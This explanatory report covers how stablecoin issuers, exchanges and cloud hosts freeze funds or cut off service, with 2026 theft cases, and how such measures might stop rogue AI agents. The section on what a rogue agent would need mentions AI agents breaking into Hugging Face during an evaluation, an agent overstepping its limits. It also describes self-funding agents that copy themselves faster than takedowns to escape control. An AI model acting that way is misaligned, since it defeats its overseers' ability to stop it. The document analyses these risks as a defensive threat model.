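# Voluntary cut-offs by stablecoin issuers, exchanges and cloud hosts, and their use against rogue AI agents

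## What private cut-offs are and why they are faster than law

A private cut-off is a company's refusal of service that stops someone from using money or computing power. A company can freeze digital dollars, block an account on a trading platform or switch off a rented server without waiting for a new law, and often without a court order. Companies have mostly used cut-offs against people, such as thieves, fraudsters, sanctioned persons and customers they no longer wanted. They might also use them against a rogue AI agent, which is an AI system that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. As of October 2026, no issuer of digital dollars is publicly known to have frozen the funds of a rogue agent that was paying its own expenses, so any lessons about freezing such agents' funds have to be inferred from cases involving human offenders.

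### One payment and one program

Suppose a customer wants to run a program on a rented server and pay in digital dollars. She starts at an exchange, a company such as Coinbase or Binance that holds customers' digital assets and trades them for other assets or ordinary money. She transfers $200 from her bank and receives 200 USDT. USDT is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to track the value of a currency, in this case one US dollar. Its issuer, Tether, creates and redeems the tokens and holds the reserves behind them. Circle does the same for a competing token, USDC.

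While the tokens stay in her account, the exchange controls them and can stop her from trading or withdrawing them. So she moves them to a self-held wallet. The blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, records how many tokens sit at each address, a string of letters and digits. Whoever has the secret key to an address can send its tokens onward. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* (2025) calls such a wallet "unhosted," meaning that the user alone controls the keys and needs no third party to make a transaction.

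If she held bitcoin, no issuer could interfere at this point, because bitcoin has none. But every USDT transfer runs through a program that Tether controls. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reprints the relevant code. Before any tokens move, the program checks whether the sender's address is on a blacklist, and only the program's owner can add an address to that list. A blacklisted address is frozen, which means it can still receive USDT but cannot send it, even though the customer has her key and no company holds her wallet.

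Next she pays the host, a company that runs customers' software on its own machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a prominent example, but she needs a host that accepts cryptocurrency. The host will probably send the tokens to an exchange to convert them to ordinary money, and the exchange can block that deposit. The host can also suspend her account or switch off the machine, which stops the program even if she still has tokens in her wallet.

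If the program is a website, it may also use a shielding service, which is Cloudflare's main business. The service sits between the site and its visitors, speeding up delivery and absorbing attacks, while the site runs elsewhere. When Cloudflare drops a customer, the site's software keeps running but loses this protection against attacks. A program with no visitors would lose very little by being dropped.

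Each of these companies is a potential chokepoint, meaning a company that can stop an activity by refusing a service many others need. The harder the company is to replace, the stronger the chokepoint. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a chapter on the policing of counterfeit goods online, makes this point about Visa, MasterCard and PayPal, which can cut off a website's revenue because their large market share leaves the site with few alternatives. Tether is similarly a strong chokepoint for anyone who already holds USDT, since nobody else can lift its freeze. A single cloud host is a weaker one, since a customer can rent from another.

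Legal scholars call the wider pattern private ordering, in which private parties, rather than legislatures and courts, make and enforce rules through contracts and technical control. Governments are usually still involved. *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, a law review article about online speech, describes a triangle of states, infrastructure companies (including payment systems) and speakers, in which states press the companies and the companies regulate the speakers. Much the same happens with companies that control money and servers, so a cut-off described as voluntary may be a response to government pressure.

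### Four degrees of "voluntary"

People use the word for cut-offs that differ a good deal in who set them going:

- The company acts on its own initiative. In December 2023 Tether began to freeze sanctioned wallets outside its own platform. According to Blockworks' *16 months later, Tether finally bends to OFAC*, it had declined in August 2022 to do this to addresses of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of funds, unless US law enforcement told it to.
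- The company acts on a private party's tip. The tip may come from a robbed exchange, a brand owner or a firm that traces stolen funds. Binance, which lost $6.3 billion to hackers in 2026, was working with partners to freeze part of the loot, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*.
- The company acts on an informal official request. An officer or agency asks, no judge has ordered anything, and the company is legally free to decline.
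- The company acts under a binding order, such as a warrant. This is voluntary in no useful sense, but many cases end here.

A single case can pass through several of these. In November 2023 the US Secret Service opened an investigation after a report from Tether, which had been working with the exchange OKX. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia later told the court that the two companies had traced roughly $250 million in USDT from confidence scams through a group of OKX accounts. Tether froze about $225 million. Its statement, quoted in Blockworks' *Tether says it froze $225M in USDT following DOJ collaboration*, mentions both a Secret Service freeze request and a "voluntary freeze" in one sentence. A federal magistrate judge issued the seizure warrant around 1 May 2025, about eighteen months after the investigation began.

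That order of events is legally possible because a freeze requires no court order, while a seizure typically does, as BlockSec's *1.26 Billion Frozen* explains. In a seizure, Tether destroys the frozen tokens and issues new ones to a government wallet. So the company held the money in place while the legal process caught up. Whether this was "voluntary" depends on the step, since the companies began the tracing unprompted but an agency had asked for the freeze.

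Many of the actions that companies call voluntary are responses to informal official requests. Tether (2025) stated that over three years it had "voluntarily assisted" with freezes in more than 900 law enforcement requests, about 460 of them from US agencies. These figures come from Tether's own press release, which gives no count of freezes made without a request. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide for owners of frozen tokens, similarly lists law enforcement requests as one of four triggers for a freeze and adds that they often come before formal legal process. Cloud hosts can act on such requests too. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) reserves the right to end a contract immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities", so a government request is grounds for termination just as a law is.

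The best evidence on how free companies are to refuse comes from an older campaign against counterfeit goods. In *Chokepoints*, Tusikov examined eight agreements from 2010 to 2013 in which firms such as Google and PayPal agreed to act against websites on behalf of trademark owners. She calls the term "voluntary agreements" "a deliberate misnomer" because officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Commission pressured the firms to varying degrees. She also found that the firms and the trademark owners shared financial and reputational interests, so coercion only partly explains the agreements. Stablecoin issuers probably also act from a mix of pressure and self-interest, since an issuer that wants good relations with regulators has its own reasons to comply with police requests.

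Whether the government orders a cut-off or only requests it matters to the person cut off, because an order leaves a document that a lawyer can challenge, while a friendly request may leave none. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, discusses Annemarie Bridy's study of an agreement under which payment companies cut off alleged copyright infringers. When someone filed a freedom of information request about the negotiations, the government produced no documents. No court would ever rule on the agreement's scope, because it was neither mandatory nor contractual. Bridy concludes that such private ordering is regulation in disguise.

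### Why these companies can act in minutes

The companies can act quickly because they already have the technical means and, in most cases, a contractual right to use them. To freeze an address, Tether signs a single transaction with its own key. According to Bitquery, a blockchain data firm, the freeze takes effect from the next block of the ledger. A cloud host needs even less because it owns the machine.

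These companies' contracts give them broad powers to cut customers off. Coinbase's user agreement allows it to suspend accounts and stop transfers, and the terms of the stablecoin issuers Tether and Paxos reserve a right to freeze tokens when the law or risk control requires it, according to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a white paper from Hong Kong. AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. It may also end any contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Cloudflare may end service at any time, even without cause or notice, according to the terms reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Cloudflare Terms of Use*.

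A stablecoin issuer's technical control extends to people its contract may not cover. Someone who received USDT from a friend may never have agreed to Tether's terms, but Tether can still blacklist that person's address because the blacklist check is part of the token's code.

Once a company has the means and the right to cut off a customer, the time a cut-off takes is mostly the time needed to decide, which can be short. *Is A Tech Company Ever Neutral?* (Ruddock and Glaser, 2022) describes Cloudflare's handling of 8chan, a forum on which three mass shooters had posted manifestos. After the third attack, in 2019, Cloudflare first said it would keep the site as a customer, then dropped it hours later following a public outcry. In 2022 it dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms after 48 hours of escalating threats. Ruddock and Glaser criticize infrastructure companies for rarely pointing to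 a pre-existing rule when they drop a customer. The criticism is fair, and the lack of a rule also helps explain the speed, since Cloudflare had no procedure to go through.

Passing a law takes months or years because a legislature has to draft, debate and vote on a bill, and opponents may stop it at any stage. In January 2012, millions of people protested against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill that would have given copyright and trademark owners more power against websites, and its sponsors withdrew it. Much of its content took effect anyway. Tusikov describes secret handshake agreements through which a small group of corporations, with tacit government backing, did what the bill would have required. Stanford CIS (2018), a law school research centre, records that the US government recruited internet providers, advertising networks and payment companies for such arrangements against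 piracy between 2011 and 2013.

The agreements took years to negotiate, however, so private rule-making is not always quick. It is faster than law in individual cases, once a company has the means to cut off access and has decided when to use it. A host can act against a rogue AI agent without a comparable agreement, because its general terms already cover security risks.

### What a rogue agent would need

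An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by browsing the web, writing and running code, and using other services. It needs computing power for as long as it runs. The model has to run on somebody's chips, either on a machine that holds a copy of it or at a company that sells access to it. Money can buy that computing power, among other things. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a paper in favour of giving agents their own wallets, lists processor time, access to models and the labour of other agents as things an agent might buy to keep itself going. An agent that steals its computing power can do without money, at least for a while. One that runs on a sponsor's machines may need money only to hire people or buy services.

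The term "rogue agent" covers two different things. The first is an agent that oversteps its task for a few hours, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models, during a security evaluation. Such an agent runs on its operator's machines and at its operator's expense. A freeze would have little effect because the agent has no funds of its own. A takedown, in which the host or the machine's owner switches off the running copy, stops it.

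A self-sustaining agent obtains its own money or computing power, and no sponsor can stop it by ceasing to pay. The fullest description so far comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, who arrange agents by how much they depend on others. Most depend on a sponsor who supplies the accounts and the machines, and revoking the credentials ends them. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its operating costs:

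$$E[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The costs are, in order, running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention one system whose maker claims it costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a full week. They also cite an agent that reportedly earned around $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Breaking even seems conceivable from these figures, but they come from different systems, and the revenue figure is based on a LinkedIn post.

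Even an agent that has enough money to keep running can be disabled by shutting down the one machine that hosts it. To escape this, it would have to copy itself to other hosts faster than anyone takes the copies down, a condition that Qu and colleagues write as λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>. The most independent agents they describe would also revise their own code and tactics as platforms responded. In April 2026 they found that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, mainly because agents still made errors that accumulated over long tasks, but they considered one possible in the near term. An agent becomes rogue when nobody entitled to direct it can still do so, so a self-funding agent that a developer deliberately launches and keeps under control is not rogue.

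An agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account, so Qu and colleagues expect it to rely on cryptocurrency. They argue that a wallet suits this purpose because nobody can disable it "at the protocol level". They are right about the wallet, but Tether can freeze any USDT in it with one transaction if it knows the address.

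## How a stablecoin freeze works

The program behind a stablecoin is called its contract, and a freeze changes one entry in the contract's records. Most of the work happens before that change, when people decide whether to make it and then sign it.

### From a request to a failed transfer

Suppose police trace a fraud victim's money to an address that holds 100,000 USDT. An officer sends Tether the address and the legal grounds for a freeze. According to BlockSec, a verified request from an agency's official email domain is enough, and in urgent cases Tether has acted on an informal email before receiving the formal paperwork. A sanctions listing or an alert from a firm that traces stolen funds can also start the process.

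Tether then reviews the request, and several of its officials must approve the freeze. Tether has not published a step-by-step account of this review. The holder of the address gets no warning or chance to object before the freeze, so Tether decides based on evidence from the agency and its own staff.

Tether makes the change from a multisignature wallet, which needs signatures from more than one key holder. One submits the proposed freeze and another confirms it. The confirmation triggers the function `addBlackList`. This function marks the address as blacklisted in a table inside the contract and leaves a public record, but the 100,000 tokens stay at that address.

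The freeze blocks the holder's next attempt to send USDT. rya-sge's *Tether USDT smart contract* (2025) reproduces the full Ethereum code. The `transfer` function checks whether the sender is blacklisted and, if so, the transaction fails. `transferFrom` lets a third party move tokens out of an address with the holder's permission, as trading services often do. It checks the address the tokens would leave, so a previously authorised service cannot move frozen tokens either.

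Neither function checks whether the recipient is frozen, so tokens sent to a frozen address on Ethereum still arrive and become stuck. BlockSec wrote in its analysis of 2025 that a frozen address can neither send nor receive, but its later guide corrects this for Ethereum, and the code supports the correction. BitOK, a blockchain analytics firm, found that 463 blacklisted wallets received $65.7 million in USDT after they were frozen, according to CoinTurk's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti*, a Turkish news report. Tether later destroyed those tokens.

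To lift a freeze, Tether calls `removeBlackList`, which clears the mark and lets the holder send tokens again. A freeze applies to an address, not to particular tokens. If the fraudster has already sent 60,000 of the 100,000 USDT to a second address, freezing the first address holds only the remaining 40,000, and Tether has to find and freeze the second address to hold the rest.

### Destruction and reissue

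A freeze keeps the money from the fraudster but does not give it back to the victim. The Ethereum contract has no function that reassigns a frozen balance to someone else. BlockSec's *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026) explains how Tether gets around this in three steps:

1. Tether calls `destroyBlackFunds` on the frozen address. The function confirms that the address is blacklisted, sets its balance to zero and subtracts 100,000 from the total supply of USDT. No function can undo this.
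2. Tether calls `issue`, which creates 100,000 new tokens and credits them to Tether's own address.
3. Tether sends the new tokens to the victim, or to a wallet that a court or agency has designated, in an ordinary transfer.

The total supply ends up the same, so Tether needs no additional reserves. A court can order Tether to take these steps but cannot technically carry them out itself. Tether has described freezing and reissuing USDT this way for a US forfeiture case against terrorist financing.

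Destroying tokens requires stronger grounds than freezing them because destruction is permanent. BlockSec reports that Tether wants a court order, a final sanctions decision or a victim's petition with good tracing evidence. Tether also checks the tracing again, since it could face legal claims if it destroyed an innocent person's tokens. BlockSec says the usual gap between freeze and destruction is 6 to 18 months.

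The destruction of frozen tokens does not by itself show that victims got their money back or that they lost it. To find out, an observer would have to find the matching issue of new tokens and the later transfer, and link both to the case. CoinTurk reports that by late November 2026 Tether had reissued $1.28 billion of the more than $7 billion it had frozen. The $1.28 billion includes tokens reissued to law enforcement as well as to victims, and Tether gave no breakdown.

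Victims may also have to pay to have their tokens reissued. A Tether lawyer quoted a 20% fee to the entity that had bought Bittok, which lost $50 million in a 2020 hack, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in CoinLab's *Tether sought 20% fees to return frozen USDT, Bloomberg says* (2026). Tether says its fees help cover legal costs. Its published rate of up to 10% is for people who sent tokens to the wrong address by mistake, so theft victims may pay a different rate.

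### How USDC differs

Circle's USDC contract also has a blacklist, but a dedicated role, the "blacklister", controls it. The blacklister can freeze an address with a single transaction, without the separate submission and confirmation that Tether's wallet requires. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026), Wu, Bai and colleagues studied freezes of both tokens on Ethereum and tracked which addresses held the blacklister role over time.

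A frozen USDC address probably cannot receive tokens. Wu and colleagues write that a freeze disables transfers "involving" the blacklisted address, which would include incoming ones. This is weak evidence, because they use the same wording for USDT, even though USDT's code lets a frozen address receive tokens.

Circle also seems to lack an equivalent of `destroyBlackFunds`. Wu and colleagues collected records of destruction only for USDT, and in July 2026 BlockSec still expected USDC and other stablecoins to acquire a destroy-and-reissue function as licensing rules matured. Without such a function, frozen USDC would stay at its address until Circle lifted the freeze or changed the contract, which it can do because the contract's code is designed to be replaceable.

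### The delay between decision and effect

A freeze takes effect as soon as the blacklist entry is on the ledger, but getting it there can take hours. With USDT, much of the delay is between the first and last signatures. BlockSec found gaps of up to 44 minutes on Tron, the blockchain that carries more than half of all USDT, and cites a Cointelegraph report that over $78 million in illicit USDT moved during such gaps. The freeze request is public once submitted, so a target may learn of it before it takes effect. On Ethereum, Wu and colleagues counted 116 sizeable outflows between submission and execution. These totalled $73.7 million, and the median delay was 5.3 hours.

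A freeze also has to compete for space on the ledger like any other transaction. Senders offer fees, and the block producers, who choose and order transactions, generally favour those who pay more. One Tether freeze with too low a fee waited more than three hours, and 100,000 USDT left the address in the meantime. Tether has offered much higher fees since the second half of 2023, so it has at least partly fixed this problem. Another eight of its freeze transactions failed between October 2021 and February 2024 because Tether had not allotted enough "gas", the unit in which Ethereum meters computation.

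Wu and colleagues argue that no issuer can fix it completely. They model the race as a contest in which the issuer spends b<sub>I</sub> on fees and the holder spends b<sub>E</sub>. The issuer's chance of getting its transaction in first is

$$P_I = \frac{b_I^r}{b_I^r + b_E^r}$$

where r measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. The holder wants to save a balance V, and the issuer wants to avoid a regulatory penalty Ψ for letting it go. As Ψ grows relative to V, the issuer's chance of winning approaches certainty, but the amount that both sides pay to block producers grows without limit.

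The logic seems right, but the model probably exaggerates the cost. With r = 1 and a penalty of twice the balance, its equations imply that the issuer spends about half of the balance on fees and still wins only 57% of the time. The fees in the study's data are much lower. The steepest increase Wu and colleagues could reconstruct on an issuer's side was a 7.5-fold rise in the fee rate for one transaction. Close races are also rare. They found only nine cases in which a large outflow ended within about four minutes of a USDT freeze, and none for USDC. The amounts in those nine cases were large, however, with a median of $3.8 million.

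### What a freeze cannot touch

The blacklist in the USDT contract applies only to USDT. If the fraudster's address also holds USDC, only Circle can freeze that. If it holds ether, the Ethereum blockchain's own currency, neither company can freeze it, because ether, like bitcoin, has no issuer. USDT on Tron has a separate contract and blacklist, so a freeze on Ethereum does not apply there.

In the Binance theft of 29 October 2026, Tether, Circle and two smaller issuers froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins, out of roughly $6.3 billion taken, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. The thief still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. Ether can sometimes be frozen too. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to freeze 8,426 of the stolen ether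 there. That was a small fraction of the ether taken, and the freeze was possible only because the thief had left some on a network with such a body.

### How much Tether has frozen

The best public count for a full year comes from BlockSec, which collected every blacklisting on Ethereum and Tron during 2025. It found 4,163 different USDT addresses, which held $1.26 billion when Tether froze them. Tron accounted for 3,506 of the addresses and $853 million of the total. About three-quarters of the $1.26 billion was in 275 addresses that each held at least $1 million, while 1,404 addresses held nothing.

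Tether reports a cumulative total for the funds it has frozen. It put the total at $4.2 billion in February 2026 and, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant, at more than $4.4 billion in April. By the end of October the total had passed $7 billion, according to The Paypers (2026). More than half of the increase since February came from the Binance theft, after which Tether froze over $1.5 billion. Public ledger data give some support to the company's claims. BlockSec (2026) counted $5.69 billion across 9,597 blacklisted addresses on 26 July, and adding the Binance freeze brings this to about $7.2 billion.

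According to BlockSec, Tether destroyed about $698 million in USDT in 2025, equal to 55.6% of the amount it froze that year. Many of the destroyed tokens came from earlier freezes, as BlockSec now points out. The $239 million that Tether destroyed in June 2025, for example, probably includes most of the roughly $225 million from confidence scams that it froze in 2023. The 55.6% is therefore not the share of 2025's frozen USDT that Tether destroyed, although EMM Legal reads it that way and BlockSec's original analysis suggested much the same.

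The removal rate of 3.6% has a similar problem. It counts only the 150 of the 4,163 addresses that Tether unfroze before the end of 2025, so EMM Legal is wrong to present it as the share of blacklisted addresses "ever" removed. An address frozen in December had only weeks to be unfrozen, and Tether sometimes unfreezes addresses in a later year, as it did in 2025 with 231 that it had blacklisted in earlier years. The 150 addresses stayed frozen for a median of 18 days and a maximum of 278.

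The share of frozen funds later released is higher with longer follow-up, at least on Ethereum. BitOK examined freezes from May 2024 to May 2026 and measured money instead of addresses. Tether later released 19% of the $481.6 million in USDT frozen on Ethereum in the first year, and 1.2% of the $403.2 million frozen in the second. The older freezes had more time to be lifted, though the kinds of cases may also have differed between the two years. Freezes look more permanent on Tron, where 94% of the USDT frozen before May 2024 was still locked two years later.

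Circle appears to reverse its freezes more often than Tether. Wu and colleagues dropped every address whose freeze the issuer had later lifted, which removed 102 of 341 USDC addresses, or 30%. The same stage removed 14.6% of USDT addresses, including some that Tether had blacklisted solely to recover tokens sent there by mistake. Some of the lifted freezes were tests, so the USDC figure is not an error rate either.

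### Balances at the moment of freezing

Wu and colleagues offer the most careful evidence on how much money is left when a freeze takes effect. They gathered all freezes of USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They excluded lifted freezes, token recoveries, addresses that had never held the token, and shared services such as exchange deposit addresses, whose balances belong to many people. For each remaining address, they calculated the balance immediately before the freeze.

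| | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen addresses before filtering | 2,418 | 341 |
| Addresses studied | 1,990 | 123 |
| Empty when frozen | 146 (7.34%) | 23 (18.7%) |
| Not empty, but under $1,000 | 250 (12.56%) | 7 (5.69%) |
| Total frozen at the addresses studied | $1.41 billion | $108 million |

About four in five USDT addresses and three in four USDC addresses still held at least $1,000. The USDC percentages are based on only 123 addresses, so I would not read much into the difference between the two tokens.

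BlockSec's count for 2025 looks much worse, with 33.7% of USDT addresses empty. The filtering explains only part of the gap, because even if every USDT address that Wu and colleagues removed had been empty, the share in their data would rise only to about 24%. The rest must come from the different blockchains and years covered, and Tron, which supplied 84% of BlockSec's addresses, is the most likely source.

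A freeze on an empty address catches no money there, but this doesn't mean the issuer was slow. The police may have asked late, or the address may have been a stop on the way to another one that Tether also froze. Tether may also have known that the address was empty and frozen it to prevent further use, which is BlockSec's explanation for many of these cases. Outsiders can't see when a request arrived, so they can't tell from the ledger whether the issuer or the investigator was slow.

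A large frozen balance may be what remains of a much larger sum, so it doesn't prove that the issuer acted quickly. BlockSec reports that 54% of blacklisted addresses had moved most of their funds before the freeze.

The timing of withdrawals is more informative than the balances. Wu and colleagues grouped each address's transfers into episodes and kept those that moved out at least $1,000 and at least 10% of the available tokens. For USDT, episodes in the last 26.5 hours before a freeze moved about $177 million, an eighth of the amount frozen. By acting a day sooner, Tether could have frozen at most roughly that much more. Another $1.55 billion left between 26.5 hours and 88 days before a freeze. Wu and colleagues describe this as evasion by holders who sensed the risk, but their test cannot detect a motive and would also count a business that paid its suppliers two months before a freeze.

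Wu and colleagues could find no public explanation for the freezing of 1,412 of the 1,990 USDT addresses, or 71%. Of the rest, 26 were on the US sanctions list, 121 were mentioned in court records, and 431 showed a pattern of transfers typical of phishing. Many of the unexplained freezes may have followed confidential police requests, but an outsider cannot tell them from freezes that Tether made on its own initiative.

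## When issuers freeze: Tether, Circle and two thefts of 2026

Tether and Circle can both freeze a thief's tokens, but they differ on when they should. Tether acts on tips and informal requests, before the formal paperwork is done. Circle's stated policy is to wait for law enforcement or a court. In April 2026, thieves who had robbed Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, moved about $230 million in USDC over about six hours, and Circle froze none of it. In October, Circle announced a freeze of more than $800 million in USDC about 73 minutes after a far larger theft from Binance began.

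### The two policies

Tether says it follows the sanctions list kept by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). It sometimes freezes an address before OFAC lists it. In April 2026 it froze more than $344 million in USDT at two addresses, on information from OFAC and US law enforcement. OFAC publicly linked the addresses to the Central Bank of Iran the next day, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. In July Tether froze another $130 million in four wallets as the Treasury widened its listings.

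Freezing the money a day before OFAC's listing meant the holder could not read about the listing and move the money first. But for that day, Tether kept $344 million frozen based on information the public could not see. The listing then provided a public reason for this freeze, but many of Tether's other freezes never get one.

Tether also freezes funds at the request of police forces around the world, and these freezes sometimes come late. Cryptonews' *Tether Freezes $49.6M in ‘Pig Butchering’ Funds* describes a confidence scam whose victims sent money between November 2022 and July 2023. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, followed the money through 19 addresses to five final wallets. Tether froze nearly $50 million in June 2024, about eleven months after the last payment, at the request of authorities in the Asia-Pacific region. Tracing and official paperwork probably caused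 most of the delay, and the freeze worked only because the scammers had left the money in those wallets.

Tether's own evidence of its speed is harder to assess. In response to a critical report associated with Blumenthal, the company said it had frozen 99% of the Iranian addresses cited there before Chainalysis labelled them as Iranian. This doesn't show how long the addresses had been in use before Tether froze them, or how much money had already passed through them.

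Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said in April 2026 that the company freezes USDC at the direction of law enforcement or courts. But the USDC terms also allow Circle to block addresses that it decides, in its sole discretion, are associated with illegal activity. Circle therefore has the contractual power to act as Tether does, at least against people who have accepted its terms, and chooses not to use it.

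The difference between "law enforcement" and "courts" in Allaire's formula matters a great deal in practice. An officer can make a request by phone or email while a theft is in progress. A court order takes days, even in a case treated as urgent. After the Binance theft, the US government asked a court to restrain the stolen USDC on 6 November and got its order on 12 November, two weeks after the theft, according to *SUA cer confiscarea a peste 1,1 miliarde de dolari în criptomonede blocate*, a Romanian news report in Financiarul. An issuer that insisted on a court order would almost never catch a hacker's money on the first day. One that accepts an officer's request sometimes could, provided that an officer is available, knows about the theft and is willing to ask.

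### What US law requires

US sanctions law requires an American company such as Circle to block property in which a sanctioned person has an interest, even without a court order. But the company has to know, or be able to find out, whose property it is, and in the first hour of a theft nobody may know who the thief is.

The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law signed in July 2025, adds a requirement that issuers licensed under it comply with any "lawful order" and have the technical ability to do so. The Act defines this as a final and valid order, issued under federal law by a court or an authorised federal agency, that requires someone to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of stablecoins. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to judicial or administrative review. An email from a detective would not normally meet this definition.

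Under the Act, an exchange may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. This applies to Tether, which is based in El Salvador. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027 or 120 days after regulators issue final implementing rules, whichever comes first. It was not in force at the time of the Drift theft.

It is less clear whether an issuer must freeze stolen tokens when no one has ordered it to. The Act also requires issuers to have the technical capabilities, policies and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. Moving stolen money is usually illegal, so a theft victim could argue that an issuer with good procedures would have stopped the transfer. The issuer could answer that this provision concerns its compliance program, and that the separate, carefully defined duty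 to obey lawful orders would be pointless if every tip created a duty to freeze. The issuer's reading seems more natural to me for tips from private parties, but the wording is open to dispute.

A voluntary freeze has weaker legal protection than a compelled one. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, protects people who rely on it in good faith when they block property. The GENIUS Act has no comparable protection for an issuer that freezes an address on its own judgement. If the issuer is wrong, it has to defend itself with its terms of service, which may not bind everyone who holds the token.

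This gives an American issuer more reason to avoid mistaken freezes than missed ones. A mistaken freeze gives an identifiable person a reason to sue, while a missed freeze used to bring little more than criticism. The victims of the Drift theft had reason to challenge how little issuers risked by not freezing funds.

### Drift: six hours without a freeze

TRM Labs (2026), another firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that Drift lost $285 million. About four-fifths of this passed through USDC, the only major token in the case that Circle could have frozen. The thieves took about six hours to move it. Circle did not act and was later sued in a class action.

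If the thieves moved the $230 million at an even pace over six hours, and Circle had frozen their addresses after the first hour, about $190 million would still have been within its reach. The true figure would probably have been lower, since thieves who see one address frozen hurry to swap the funds in their other addresses. But six hours is a long time for a theft of this kind, and even a slow decision would have saved some of the money.

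Circle did not steal the money, and no order required it to stop the theft. To win, the plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that a company able to stop a stranger's theft is legally responsible for failing to do so, and courts are generally reluctant to impose such duties. The plaintiffs' best argument is that only Circle controls the blacklist, so the victims had no one else to turn to.

ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, argued that Drift was part of a pattern. By his count, Circle had failed to freeze $420 million in illicit funds in time. The addresses that Wu and colleagues studied on Ethereum held $108 million in USDC when Circle froze them, over a period of almost eight years. The $420 million is one critic's selection of cases, judged with hindsight, and it includes no estimate of how many innocent people's funds a quicker policy would have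 frozen. Still, Drift alone accounts for more than that $108 million, so the charge that Circle lets a lot of stolen money through doesn't depend on the details of the tally. Critics also found Circle's caution hard to reconcile with its freeze of 16 business wallets.

Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia Business School, sided with Circle. He argued that if the company froze tokens at its own discretion, one executive with his own commercial interests would be making law for everyone who uses the tokens, without a hearing or a published standard.

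His argument is most persuasive when people disagree about whether a theft took place. In 2022 a trader took about $110 million from the platform Mango Markets by manipulating prices, and said openly that he had used the platform as designed. A jury convicted him of fraud, but in 2025 a judge threw out the convictions. If an issuer had frozen his money within the hour, it would have settled in practice a question on which a jury and a judge later disagreed.

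Malekan's argument is stronger against long freezes without review than against fast, short ones that a court then reviews. A mistaken freeze does some harm to the person affected, but Circle can lift it. Circle can't retrieve USDC that a thief has already exchanged for bitcoin. An executive who waits is also making a decision, and the delay often leaves no funds for a court to rule on.

### Binance: the first 80 minutes

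The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 is a much better test, because several tracing firms published detailed figures. The thieves spent months getting in. According to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026), Binance's own report says they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools to reach the system that signs transfers from the exchange's hot wallets, which it keeps online to pay withdrawals. US authorities attribute the theft to North Korea, which denies it.

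The following timeline combines the ledger times in Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* with the account of the response in The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack*. All times are UTC.

- **28 October.** A new wallet receives three small payments through Tornado Cash to cover transaction fees.
- **29 October, about 16:00.** The thieves install a program on Ethereum that can empty a wallet in bulk. They rehearse with it on a wallet of their own.
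- **20:05.** Money starts to leave. Within four minutes, five Binance wallets send 233 million XRP, the currency of a blockchain called the XRP Ledger, to a single address.
- **20:20.** Binance's bitcoin wallet sends out 18,270 bitcoin. At the same time its Tron wallet loses 612.7 million USDT within two minutes.
- **20:24.** One transaction on Ethereum takes 167,464 ether and 63 kinds of token, including about 1.6 billion USDT.
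- **20:38.** By this time Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the non-profit security group SEAL, has warned Tether.
- **Shortly after 21:00.** Tether and Circle begin to freeze addresses.
- **21:15.** Binance acknowledges a "potential security issue".
- **21:18.** Circle announces its freeze. Tether announces its own seven minutes later.

On Ethereum the thieves exploited a feature, introduced in May 2025, that lets a wallet's owner authorise a program to act for the wallet. The authorisation names the program but no recipient or amount. It also has to match the wallet's transaction counter exactly, and the counter on Binance's busy wallet kept advancing. The thieves therefore submitted 50 authorisations for 50 consecutive values, and one of them matched. It stayed valid, so they could keep collecting new deposits. Binance cancelled it at 00:10, almost four hours after the thieves had submitted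 it and about three hours after Tether and Circle had begun freezing addresses.

Tether claims to have frozen the funds "within 30 minutes of the incident", in The Paypers' paraphrase. Crypto Valley Journal puts the first freezes about an hour after the outflows began, but The Straits Times reports that Tether began freezing funds less than 30 minutes after Monahan's warning, so Tether is probably counting from the warning. If so, it acted quickly, on a private researcher's suspicion and before Binance had publicly confirmed anything.

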